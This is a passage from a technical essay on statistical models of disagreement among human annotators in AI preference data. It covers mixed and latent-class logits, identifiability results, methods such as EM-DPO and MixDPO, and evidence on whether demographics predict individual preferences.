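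The next check is whether the flexible model predicts the choices of annotators left out of training better than a pooled model and a logit with a few simple interaction terms. Modeling even large disagreements may improve predictions only modestly. In the earlier example, where half the annotators like caution and half dislike it just as much, the pooled model gives the actual choices a geometric mean probability of 53%. A model given every annotator's exact weights reaches 57%. Real characteristics separate people less cleanly, so a gain of one percentage point could still reflect a substantial disagreement if it exceeds its standard error across annotators.

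If the network beats the pooled model but not the model with interaction terms, the developer should report the interaction model. It is easier to explain, and its estimates were far more precise on the Swiss travel data.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

All this assumes that annotators have preferences to measure, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often may not. PRISM participants scored answers from 1 to 100, and the paper examines 44 cases in which a participant scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the cases to be non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion, and 14 to be preferences made up on the spot.

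These 44 cases were picked because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. In a wider count, 136 of 683 pairs with near-identical prompts (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But in more than half of those 136 pairs the answers were different, which is a good reason to give different scores. The opening turn in PRISM also shows several answers at once, and a plain greeting may look worse next to a better one. Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem, because someone who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day still ranks the answers in the same order.

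Ghafouri and colleagues measured the consequences in another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. The paper reports that removing the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation in the appendix, with five randomly drawn annotators per prompt, there were 17 reversals when only the consistent half voted.

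Removing these annotators could also remove a point of view. The inconsistency measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random sets of that person's ratings. Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild from severe cases will also score as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

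Inconsistent choices can hide a group difference or create a false one. If 30% of choices are coin flips, a true weight of 1 appears as 0.67 and a weight of −1 as −0.67, so a gap of 2 between two groups shrinks to 1.34. If both groups have a true weight of 1 but only one makes 30% of its choices at random, a false gap of 0.33 appears. Random choices also shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones, with a weight of 2 falling to 1.19, which slightly distorts the ratios between weights.

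In PluriHarms, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. That makes inconsistency hiding a real difference between groups a bigger worry than inconsistency creating a false one. However, the analysis covered only 97 annotators and could have missed a modest link between these characteristics and inconsistency.

Developers can measure inconsistency by showing annotators some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, each after at least 20 others, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each person to judge individuals. At 67 comparisons per annotator, 8% is only about five repeats, too few to judge one person, but 100 annotators would supply about 500, enough to compare groups. Repeats also help to interpret an even split within a group. Members who are guessing will make the same choice again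 half the time, whereas nearly all members will do so if half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.

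## What disagreement remains hidden among people with the same recorded characteristics?

A structural logit gives the same weights to everyone whose recorded characteristics are the same. Take a group of French graduates in their fifties who match on everything the developer recorded. Half of them like cautious answers, with a weight of 1 on caution, and the other half dislike them, with a weight of −1. If answer A is x units more cautious than answer B, the group's chance of picking A is

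½·σ(x) + ½·σ(−x) = ½

because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). The group splits evenly on every such pair, so the best-fitting weight on caution is zero. More data from similar people would only make the developer more confident in that zero. Within each type of annotator, the structural logit is still a pooled model.

Uneven splits are misleading too. If 70% of the group have a weight of 1 on caution and 30% have a weight of −1, the group picks the more cautious of two answers 59% of the time when the answers differ by one unit of caution. The fitted weight is then 0.37, which implies a mild preference for caution that nobody in the group has.

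### What pairwise choices can reveal

A more flexible function of z cannot distinguish these people, because they have the same z. The developer could instead fit a model that allows for hidden differences, but the data may not contain enough information to estimate them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one binary choice per person cannot determine how preferences are distributed, even with infinitely many people. Their proof is the calculation above. A population split evenly between β and −β picks A half the time whatever β is, so the data are the same whether people disagree mildly, disagree strongly or are all indifferent.

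The ambiguity is not limited to even splits. Let f(β) be the distribution of weights in the group and x the feature difference between the answers. Since σ(u) − ½ only changes sign when u does, the chance of picking A is

P(A) = ½ + ∫ [σ(β·x) − ½] · ½[f(β) − f(−β)] dβ

The choices therefore depend only on how many more people hold each taste than hold its exact opposite. For example, a group in which 60% have a weight of 1 on caution and 40% have −1 makes the same pairwise choices as a group in which 20% have a weight of 1 and 80% have a weight of 0. So does a group in which everyone has a weight of 1 but makes 80% of their choices at random. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (Gautier and Le Pennec, 2011) proves that choices also depend only on these differences in a more general model that doesn't assume logit noise.

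Gautier and Le Pennec also show that binary choices can reveal the full distribution of tastes if no two people have exactly opposite tastes and the feature differences vary widely enough. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) gives a practical case of the first condition, in which one weight has the same sign for everyone. That weight might be on price for consumer goods, or on accuracy for AI answers if nobody prefers errors.

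The earlier example, in which all annotators like detail but disagree about caution, meets the first of these requirements. An answer with one extra unit of detail wins 73% of the time, but only 69% if it is also one unit more cautious or one unit less cautious. No single pair of weights could make both changes in caution lower the win rate, so the pattern is evidence that annotators weigh caution differently.

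The evidence gets weaker as the groups come closer to being exact opposites. For the drop from 73% to 69% to be twice its standard error, a developer needs about 1,000 comparisons of each kind. If the weight on detail were 0.1 instead of 1, the drop would be half a percentage point and the developer would need about 70,000 of each. Such a drop could also occur if the annotators all preferred a moderate amount of caution.

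Assuming a small number of types can also help identify hidden disagreement. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if two types of people each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, anonymous pairwise choices among at least five items determine both types' scores, except in a set of cases with measure zero. Four items are too few if the types' shares are unknown, because they form only six pairs and there are seven unknowns. The unknowns are the first type's share and three free scores for each type, since comparisons can't fix the zero point. Five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

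The exceptions include two equally common types with opposite tastes. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* calls such cases pathological and suggests that analysts could assume they don't occur. That assumption is reasonable for exact opposites, but a population could still be close to an exception, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a finite dataset can identify the types in it because it assumes unlimited data.

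### Why a third answer helps

Suppose the French graduates choose among three answers with caution scores of 1, 0 and −1. Someone with a weight of 1 picks the most cautious answer 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the least cautious one 9%. For someone with a weight of −1, the first and last figures are swapped. The evenly split group therefore picks the middle answer 24% of the time, whereas indifferent people would pick it a third of the time.

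| Weights on caution in the group | More cautious of two answers | Most cautious of three | Middle of three | Least cautious of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| All 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 60% 1, 40% −1 | 55% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 20% 1, 80% 0 | 55% | 40% | 32% | 28% |

The reason is the curvature of the choice formula. Let u be the utility of answer A when every other answer has a utility of zero. For small u,

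two answers: P(A) = 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 + …

three answers: P(A) = 1/3 + 2u/9 + u²/27 + …

Averaging over people replaces u with its mean and u² with its mean square. If people's tastes are opposed, the mean is zero but the mean square isn't. Only the formula for three answers contains the mean square.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, prove that such choices determine the entire distribution of weights, without assuming that it has a particular shape. Chidambaram and colleagues apply their theorem to AI feedback, where one choice per person is enough under these conditions:

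- People choose from at least three answers.
- Their weights are independent of the features of the answers they see.
- The features of each answer can take any value in an open set around zero, so they vary in every direction, including by very small amounts.
- The moments mₗ = ∫ ‖β‖ˡ f(β) dβ are finite and satisfy the Carleman condition, Σ mₗ^(−1/l) = ∞.

The Carleman condition ensures that the moments grow slowly enough to determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it, but the log-normal, a common choice for weights that must be positive, does not. The theorem also assumes logit noise and a utility that is linear in known features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the nonlinear case open. A developer who wants the distribution for each type of annotator needs the conditions to hold within each type.

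In PRISM's opening turn and in Community Alignment, annotators choose among up to four answers. Splitting these choices into pairs, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, can be misleading. In the evenly split group, the middle answer would win only 39% of its pairs against each of the others. A model that treats the pairs as separate choices would predict 50%, even if it allowed for the two opposed tastes, so the shortfall would appear in its estimates as a dislike of moderation.

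Neither dataset meets all the conditions. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their tastes may not be independent of the answers they saw. The shared prompts in Community Alignment avoid this problem, but most of their answers are deliberately diverse, so sets of nearly identical answers are probably rare. Yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer contains a joke, can't vary by small amounts. Developers would therefore have to assume a shape for the distribution rather than rely on the theorem alone.

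Estimates of this hidden disagreement would also depend heavily on the formula assumed for how annotators choose. Annotators who pick the middle answer as a safe compromise could hide a split. If the middle answer were badly written, the data could show a split where none exists.

### Several choices from the same person

Pairs are enough if each person judges many different ones. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that a person's choice probabilities satisfy

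log( P / (1 − P) ) = β·x

for each feature difference x. These are linear equations in β, with a unique solution if the feature differences vary in every direction. But each comparison gives a choice instead of a probability, and the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features. The 67 comparisons of a typical Community Alignment annotator can't determine 84 separate weights.

One annotator's comparisons can estimate the weight on a single feature fairly well. If every pair differs by one unit of caution and the annotator's true weight is 1, 67 comparisons estimate that weight with a standard error of about 0.28. The 19 comparisons of a typical PRISM participant give a standard error of about 0.52, which is still small enough to distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of −1.

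Two comparisons per person are enough to show whether a group is split or its members are indifferent. In the evenly split group, 61% of people would choose the same way both times, compared with 50% of indifferent people.

Recovering average utility takes a few more, and Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many. In their setting, each person judges the same pair d times. They write the utility gap as a series:

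log( P / (1 − P) ) = Σₖ [Pᵏ − (1 − P)ᵏ] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If A wins W of the d comparisons, the estimate H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0, equals on average the sum of the first d terms of the series. The rest of the series shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats a developer needs to rank options whose average utilities differ by Δ therefore grows only with log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this.

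In the earlier joke example, the pooled model ranks the wrong answer first. With five repeats per person and enough people, the estimated average gap is −0.02. This is far from the true −0.8 but has the right sign, which it would not have with four repeats.

The theory treats a person's repeated choices as independent, which is doubtful for people who remember what they chose a few minutes ago. Getting several votes from one person can also be hard. Aiyer and Shao cite January 2024 data showing that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

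### Mixed logits and latent classes

To use this information, developers can add hidden differences to the structural logit. In a mixed logit, annotator i has the weights

βᵢ = θ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is a personal deviation, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The function θ(z) is now the average taste of people with characteristics z, and Σ measures how much those people differ from one another. Σ can also depend on z, for example if older annotators disagree among themselves more than younger ones do.

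All of an annotator's choices share one deviation. The likelihood therefore multiplies the probabilities of those choices before averaging over the possible deviations:

Lᵢ = ∫ ∏ⱼ P(choice j | θ(zᵢ) + η) · f(η) dη

This lets the model use the fact that someone who has picked the cautious answer several times will probably do so again. The integral has no simple formula, so software usually draws many values of η at random and averages the results. With 84 features, Σ contains 84 variances and 3,486 covariances, so developers would have to limit which weights can vary in this way.

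A normal distribution has a single peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. If a developer fitted one to the evenly split group, with several choices per person, the estimated mean weight would be zero and the variance would be large. The developer would see that people disagree, but not that they form two camps.

A latent-class logit divides people into K hidden classes, each with its own weights. Characteristics can affect the share of people in each class:

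P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ πₖ(z) · σ(βₖ·x)

Here a neural network produces the shares πₖ(z). For example, a class that prefers caution might include 70% of annotators over 50 and 40% of younger ones. Even if each class's weights θₖ are fixed, the model can represent older people as more likely to prefer caution without treating them all alike. The developer could also give each class its own function θₖ(z), but this would require much more data.

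The classes still need interpretation. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement in preference data often comes from underspecified requests, style or refusals rather than from simple annotation errors. Two classes might therefore reflect different readings of a vague prompt rather than different values.

### Finding hidden types while training language models

Researchers often fit latent classes with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs to each class and refitting the classes. Suppose two classes are equally common and have weights of 1 and −1 on caution. An annotator compares four pairs of answers that differ by one unit of caution, and picks the more cautious answer in three of them. That record is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely in the first class, so the annotator has an 88% probability of belonging to it.

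Chidambaram and colleagues combine this procedure with direct preference optimization in a method called EM-DPO. It starts with K copies of a language model, one for each class. The expectation step calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to class k:

γᵢₖ = πₖ ∏ⱼ Pₖ(choice j) / Σₗ πₗ ∏ⱼ Pₗ(choice j)

Pₖ is the probability that copy k assigns to a choice, and the product runs over all of the annotator's choices. The maximisation step sets each class's share πₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over annotators. It then trains each copy on everyone's choices, weighting annotator i's choices by γᵢₖ. The two steps repeat. The method requires a record of which choices came from the same annotator, but no other information about that person. It produces a set of language models, which the team then combines into one that limits the worst loss to any class.

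For one test, the team simulated three personalities that choose among short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase has a score on each of five personality traits, and each personality is a list of weights on those traits. The first is (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), the second is its negative, and the third is (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). They make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the simulated annotators, who each make a single choice among two or three phrases. For each personality, the table shows how often the best of the resulting models predicted its choices correctly.

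| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained with the true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One ordinary DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

A third option helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the accuracy of 58.4% is only about a third of the way from guessing to the accuracy possible with the true labels. For the third personality, accuracy was lower with three options than with two, and a single ordinary model did better than either. This contradicts Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that three options performed best on both accuracy and their other measure. The theorem applies to an unlimited number of people and doesn't show how many are enough.

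In a second test, each simulated user answered 32 survey questions according to opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. EM-DPO, trained without country labels, reached accuracies between 71% and 77%, close to those of models trained with the labels. A single DPO model did nearly as well, at 68% to 75%, and was more accurate than EM-DPO for Indonesia and Mexico. The simulation drew each answer separately from the national percentages, so no user held a consistent minority view across questions. A test with real people who disagree with their compatriots would be more relevant to disagreement among people with the same recorded characteristics.

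EM-DPO can reach a poor solution if its initial guesses are bad. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest basing those guesses on annotators' demographics, which would be another way to combine hidden types with recorded characteristics. A related method, *MoPLEx* (2026), fits hidden types to rankings of several answers. It assigns each ranking to a type separately, even when several rankings come from the same person.

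### Differences in strength but not in direction

*MixDPO*, from January 2026, adds the mixed logit's randomness to a single number, the strength β with which a choice responds to the reward. Its loss averages over a distribution of strengths:

−log E_β[ σ(β · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) ]

The distribution of β is either log-normal or gamma, and its parameters are trained along with the language model. Both distributions keep β positive, so if answer A has the higher reward, nobody in the model prefers B, and people differ only in how reliably they pick A. The model therefore cannot represent the French graduates who dislike caution. The paper acknowledges this limit and describes its subject as disagreement in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality.

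The method still often improved language models. The team trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare their answers with those of versions without preference training. On PRISM, Pythia's win rate rose from 51.1% with ordinary DPO to 59.6% with log-normal strengths and 62.3% with gamma strengths. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the log-normal version again did slightly better than DPO, but the gamma version did much worse. Its win rate was 58.2% compared with DPO's 69.3% for Pythia, and 54.9% compared with 71.6% for Llama.

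*MixDPO* also reports results for PRISM subgroups defined by age, gender, education and employment. It uses the margin, which is the log probability the language model gives the answer a participant chose minus the log probability it gives the one they rejected. With Pythia, every subgroup's average margin was at least as high as under ordinary DPO, and the average across subgroups was higher. This is encouraging, but larger margins don't necessarily mean that the model ranks more pairs correctly. For example, doubling every margin wouldn't change any of the rankings.

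The team interprets the variance of β as a measure of how much preferences differ within a dataset. This variance was generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for Anthropic's data. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found a strong hidden conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's data, so a low variance of β doesn't mean that people agree.

The variance is hard to interpret even as a measure of strength. If a prompt has only one pair of answers, a flexible reward can match any choice probability under any distribution of β by widening or narrowing the reward gap between them. The estimated distribution of β then depends partly on the model's architecture and training, and the variance did develop differently in different language models.

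### Learning from each annotator's own choices

Instead of estimating how tastes are distributed, developers can estimate the taste of each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do this with a reward of the form

rᵢ = wᵢ · φ(prompt, answer)

A language model learns the features φ from everyone's comparisons, while each annotator has a separate list of weights wᵢ. Training requires an anonymous identifier for each annotator but no recorded characteristics. To adapt the reward to a new person, developers keep φ fixed and fit only that person's weights by ordinary logistic regression.

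Barreto and colleagues tested this mainly on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They didn't give the model these properties, so it had to learn its own features. For 500 simulated people not used in training, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly after ten comparisons from each person, and it adapted well with 30.

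The team also tried a simpler method, which took the features of an ordinary pooled reward model and fitted new weights on them for each person. This did no better than the pooled model. Training on everyone's choices without annotator identifiers had apparently produced features that could not represent what people disagreed about, so developers may be unable to personalize a pooled model by adding weights afterwards.

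Another test used publicly available reward models as annotators, and the method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. Neither test used the choices of individual people, whose tastes may be harder to learn than a list of 13 likes and dislikes.

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between a model's error in training and its error across the whole population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. This supports recruiting many annotators, but a single pairwise choice from each person cannot separate opposed tastes from indifference. A developer who wants to learn personal weights therefore needs many people and several comparisons from each.

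*PEBS* makes a much smaller correction. It keeps a pooled reward model and learns how each annotator converts the reward r into a score from 0 to 100:

score = αᵢ·r + bᵢ

With few scores per person, separate estimates of the slope αᵢ and offset bᵢ would be erratic, so the method pulls them towards the population average. This is called shrinkage. The weight on a person's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

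where τ² is the variance of the true values across people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. The less the data reveal about someone, the more the average counts.

*PEBS* tested its method on 1,394 PRISM participants with stable identifiers and at least six scores each. Compared with using one slope and offset for everyone, the method reduced the typical error in predicting a participant's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The share of pairs it ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a straight line with a positive slope can't change the order of two answers. The method therefore can't represent someone who prefers the answer that everyone else rejects. Part of the gain remained when the rewards were shuffled, so some of it came only from learning that certain people give higher scores than others.

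The third approach does not need annotator identifiers. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several Bradley-Terry reward models together and lets their shares depend on the prompt. A second stage adjusts the shares using extra context, such as a user's instructions, demographics or past behaviour, and needs only a few comparisons that include this context. Shen and colleagues report that the full method matches fully supervised approaches.

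The first stage uses only anonymous pairs, so if half the people who ask a question want one answer and half want the other, it can't distinguish them from people who have no preference. The experiments didn't face this problem of anonymous people. In two of the training datasets, the team created the conflicts by mixing ratings of the same answers on different criteria. The formula is still close to a latent-class version of the structural logit, and replacing the prompt with annotator characteristics would give the shares πₖ(z).

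A developer can also use shrinkage to combine θ(z) with personal weights, by pulling each person's estimate towards the average for people with the same characteristics instead of the average for the whole population. Suppose individual weights on caution vary around θ(z) with a standard deviation of 1, and each comparison involves answers one unit apart. For someone whose true weight is 1, the person's own choices would count for about half of the estimate after five comparisons, 79% after 19 and 93% after 67. Before the first comparison, the developer has only θ(z), so recorded characteristics matter most for new users and annotators who have made few choices.

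## How well do annotator characteristics predict what people prefer?

How much θ(z) tells a developer about a new user depends on how far differences in taste go with recorded characteristics. The mixed logit, in which annotator i has the weights θ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, gives this a precise meaning. For any one weight, characteristics explain the share

Var[θ(z)] / (Var[θ(z)] + Var[η]).

This share ranges from zero, where the structural logit is no better than a pooled model, to 100%, where people with the same records have the same tastes. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of it for AI feedback. The closest evidence comes from a few studies of how groups judge AI answers and from a larger literature on how people label texts as offensive, polite or harmful.

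### Group differences in judgements of AI answers

In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues tested for group differences in three ways. The first test found the differences in topics mentioned earlier. 11% of the coefficients linking a topic to gender, age, ethnicity, religion or region of birth were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. But these differences in what people ask reveal little about which answers they prefer.

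The second test ranked the 21 language models separately for each region. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama 2 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models.

The third test simulated a panel of participants choosing one model for everyone. In the US data, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than those chosen by 100 representative participants. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole better but non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, so there was plenty of disagreement that participants' characteristics might have explained.

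Petrova and colleagues found that age mattered most in their much larger British and American sample. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. But many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score, so a slight change in preferences could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have tested the models on different things. People aged 55 or over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for people under 35. Older participants could therefore have had weaker or noisier preferences as well as different ones.

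Age made little difference in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared marketing ideas from different language models. Model rankings were similar across age groups between 25 and 64, and larger shifts appeared only in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations. However, among people aged 25 to 54, about two thirds of the models' Bradley-Terry scores were within 0.15 of zero. A model with a score of 0.15 beats one with a score of zero only 54% of the time, so there were few clear differences between models for the age groups to disagree about.

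*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) used PRISM's harm scores instead of overall preferences. Women's scores were 4.2 points lower than men's (interval 2.5 to 5.9). There were no clear differences between age groups, and an index of cultural values in the participant's country of birth had an estimated effect close to zero. The type of conversation mattered more than gender, with scores 6.1 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones.

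None of these figures can be converted directly into a share of variance. They suggest that groups differ in their judgements of AI answers, but the differences depend on the topic, the models and the question.

### Learning individuals instead of groups

Studies of text labels offer a more direct test, because they can measure how much information about the annotator improves a model's predictions. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which US annotators had recorded their age, gender, race and education.

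| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict which label an individual annotator gave a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's four characteristics, the annotator's arbitrary ID number, or both. They trained each version 30 times and scored it with macro-averaged F1, which weights rare and common labels equally.

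The first test used new texts, but the model had been trained on other labels from the same annotators. Adding the four characteristics improved the predictions on all five tasks. Adding each annotator's identifying number instead improved them much more, and adding the characteristics as well made no substantial difference.

In the second test, the annotators were new too, and the gains from characteristics became negligible on every task. If the model had learned how age or race affects labels, it should have been able to apply this to new people.

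To find out what the model had learned, Orlikowski and colleagues went back to the first test and separated annotators with a unique combination of characteristics from those who shared theirs with others. In the intimacy data, for instance, one annotator was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, while 16 were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. The characteristics improved predictions mostly for annotators with unique profiles, which identify them individually. For annotators with common profiles, there was no consistent or substantial gain.

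A structural logit could make the same mistake if developers did not split the data by annotator.

The failure on new annotators is strong evidence against large, simple effects of these characteristics, but weaker evidence against small ones. The safety data had only 86 training annotators, and the intimacy and offensiveness data had about 180, which is very few for estimating the effects of race, age and education together. The sentiment data had 1,036, but Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that they were all over 50, so that dataset could not reveal a difference between young and old.

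### Studies that find demographics useful

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model contains several small networks, called experts. For each prediction, a selector chooses two or three experts based on the text, the annotator's demographics and a learned code for that annotator. The idea is that people from similar groups may judge texts in similar ways, so an expert can specialise in their judgements.

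The team tested the expert model on offensiveness, politeness and safety labels. They also tested it on 17,172 people's ratings of the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, and on 589 people's ratings of how well doctors communicated with patients. Of the models compared, the expert model had the lowest average error in every demographic category on toxicity, every category but race on offensiveness, and every category but gender on doctors' communication. On safety, where demographics predicted ratings poorly, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

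These results are weaker evidence for demographics than they seem. One of the main models used for comparison also used demographics, so outperforming it shows that the network's design helps but doesn't isolate the value of the characteristics. In four of the datasets, 85% to 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so the model could use their individual codes. Toxicity is the most convincing case because the overlap was only 40%, and it also has by far the most annotators.

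*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of annotator characteristics more clearly. The study used nine prompted language models and four trained for the task to predict whether a given annotator would call a text offensive. Its three datasets have an average of 81, 33 and 9 annotators per text. In one version, the models were given only the text. In another, they were also given the annotator's characteristics and had to reason about how these might matter before predicting. The table gives averages over all datasets and models.

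| | Prompted, text only | Prompted, with demographics | Trained, text only | Trained, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for individuals | 58.7% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Squared error for group averages | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Squared error for the average of all annotators | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

Demographics made no difference to the prompted models' predictions for individuals and made the trained models' predictions slightly worse. For group averages, they cut the error by about a tenth. The largest gains were for the average of all annotators, but that average is a property of the text, so these gains are not evidence about who disagrees with whom. Wang and colleagues found that demographics improved the models' estimates of how a typical crowd would react. Including information about different readers may simply help a language model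 estimate the average reader's reaction.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement about the same text is associated with demographics. A single characteristic explained at most 6.2%, 2.6% and 1.7% of it in the three datasets. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

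Their figures are more useful here than the one in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and residual error together. Demographics can explain only why people disagree about the same tweet, so the 92% has little bearing on whether demographics explain that disagreement.

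### Why groups can differ when individuals are hard to predict

In the earlier example with 770 annotators, half of them over 50, the older group's average weight on caution was 0.3 higher, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Individual weights varied around each group's average with a standard deviation of 1. But age explains only

0.15² / (0.15² + 1²) ≈ 2%

of the variation in the weight. If a developer picks one annotator from each age group at random, the older one has the higher weight only 58% of the time.

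Knowing annotators' characteristics may not improve accuracy, even when groups differ widely in their preferences. Suppose 80% of older annotators and 55% of younger ones choose the more cautious of two answers. The cautious answer is then the best guess for everyone, and with equally large groups it is right 67.5% of the time whether or not the developer knows anyone's age. Yet if the answers are one unit apart, the weights in a logit would be very different, 1.39 for older annotators and 0.20 for younger ones. Knowing age does improve a score based on predicted probabilities, raising the geometric mean probability of the actual choices from 53% to 55%.

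Wang and colleagues give a general formula for the effect of averaging. If the model predicts the average judgement of n annotators, its expected squared error is

(error in the systematic part) + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of the individual quirks that characteristics can't explain. Suppose σ² is 0.22 and demographics halve the systematic error from 0.010 to 0.005. For a single annotator, the total falls from 0.230 to 0.225, a gain of 2% that would be easy to overlook. For the average of 50 annotators from the same group, it falls from 0.0144 to 0.0094, a gain of 35%. The characteristics are equally informative in both cases.

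A group can also differ sharply from the rest but account for little of the overall variation, especially if it is small. In the sexism study, the odds of annotators from Africa labelling a tweet as sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group, even though all demographics and residual error together accounted for just 8% of the variance.

A model that predicts individual preferences badly can therefore still show a developer clearly whether older people tend to prefer more cautious answers. But its predictions are little reason to give cautious answers to a particular 60-year-old.

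### What language models assume about groups

Recruiting enough annotators from every group is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of a group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data that Orlikowski's team had assembled. For each text, they scored from 0 to 1 how similar the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings were to the group members' actual ratings.

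Without a demographic profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile helped most of the base models, which have learned only to continue text. Among instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Profiles for white annotators and men brought the ratings slightly closer to the real ones. Profiles for Black annotators lowered the similarity by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness, where the profile for Black women lowered it by 0.087.

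The models' ratings showed group differences that were larger than the real ones or almost absent from the human ratings. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale, while their profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's real distribution for a text often comes from one or two people, but the averages over thousands of texts are more reliable.

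Xu and colleagues had mixed results with the same technique. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played each annotator, its average error on offensiveness was 0.78 points, compared with 0.82 for always predicting the average rating. On politeness, its error was 0.93, worse than the 0.85 from predicting the average.

A structural logit estimates group differences from the choices of real people, so its estimates don't depend on how a language model would simulate those people. A developer who filled gaps in the data with simulated annotators would lose that advantage.

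### How far do labels carry over to preferences?

In the structural logit, a politeness rating reflects how an annotator perceives a feature of the answer (φ), while a choice between two answers also depends on how much she cares about that feature (θ). Two annotators might agree that an answer is blunt, but one finds that refreshing and the other finds it rude. Weak demographic effects on politeness labels therefore don't rule out strong effects on the weight people give to politeness.

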